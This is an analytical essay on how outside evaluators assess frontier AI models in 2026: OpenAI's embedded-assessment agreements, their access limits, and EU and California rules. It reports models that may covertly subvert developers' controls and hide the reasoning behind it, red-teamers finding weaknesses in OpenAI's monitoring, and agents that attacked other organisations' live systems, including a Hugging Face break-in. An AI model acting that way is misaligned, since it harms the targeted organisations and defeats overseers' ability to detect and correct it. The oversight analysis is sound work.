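Outside evaluators often get very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms.

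Some outsiders have had deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers otherwise can't tell what a redaction hides. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

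The Hugging Face investigators had less time, starting with two days on site and eventually getting six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. More access would have given the investigators even more to read, so this kind of investigation also needs more people and more days.

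### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study, and the assessors have published some of their own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it can publish |
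|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
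| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's work looks the most like a test of a whole safety case. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers depend on one another. If a model can subvert controls without revealing its reasoning, finding no subversion during internal use is much weaker evidence of safety.

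OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

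Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail about conditions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee.

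But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, it could have told the board committee, but not the public, what it found in the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face. A follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 is supposed to bring broader access, and would be a good time to change this rule.

Goodfire supplements OpenAI's work more than it independently checks it. thezvi compares its role to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's analysis may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as oversight.

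### Whether this is "employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The November terms fall well short of that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. According to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

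Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, this may be the most damaging restriction, because a worried employee can't speak to the assessors at any length without the company knowing. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to quietly walk back.

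OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI also has legitimate security concerns, because every outsider with an employee's access is another person attackers can target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

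thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Security doesn't explain this omission, because much of that work would not require access to a model's weights. For example, an assessor could check incident logs to see whether staff kept to the 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

Anthropic has offered an evaluator more access, but the evaluator is less independent. In mid-September it announced the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have employee-like access. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so an evaluator who found a serious fault would be criticising a product that colleagues help to sell. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict, according to NPR.

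The nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. METR discloses that it gets free computing from them, shares a building with some of their staff, and employs people who have close personal relationships with people who work at them. The field is so small that few people with the necessary skills have no such connections. Apart from the computing, METR doesn't take payment from the companies, and it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it can probably afford to turn down bad terms. It has also reviewed the misalignment and automated-research sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but reviewing a company's report is a much weaker check than working inside the company.

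### Duties that apply before release

No law yet requires developers to let outsiders evaluate their models, as NPR found in September. Several rules do apply to models before release in other ways.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, even if training hasn't finished. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks at set points during development. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

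Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

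The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but the agents in these incidents attacked other organisations' live systems. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended a break-in. The Commission probably has a stronger case over models that the companies later sold than over one that OpenAI deactivated without releasing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

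California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may not cover most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

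The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators, so an employee in Korbak's position would be much better protected writing to the attorney general than talking to METR.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its four assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, a court will have held a developer responsible for harm from models that no customer was using, which will give developers a strong financial reason to take as much care over a test as over a release.

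Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September. They have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before it is settled what they should audit against. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But its four assessors will mostly study models, tests and monitoring, so OpenAI may still need an auditor to check whether it keeps its own rules.
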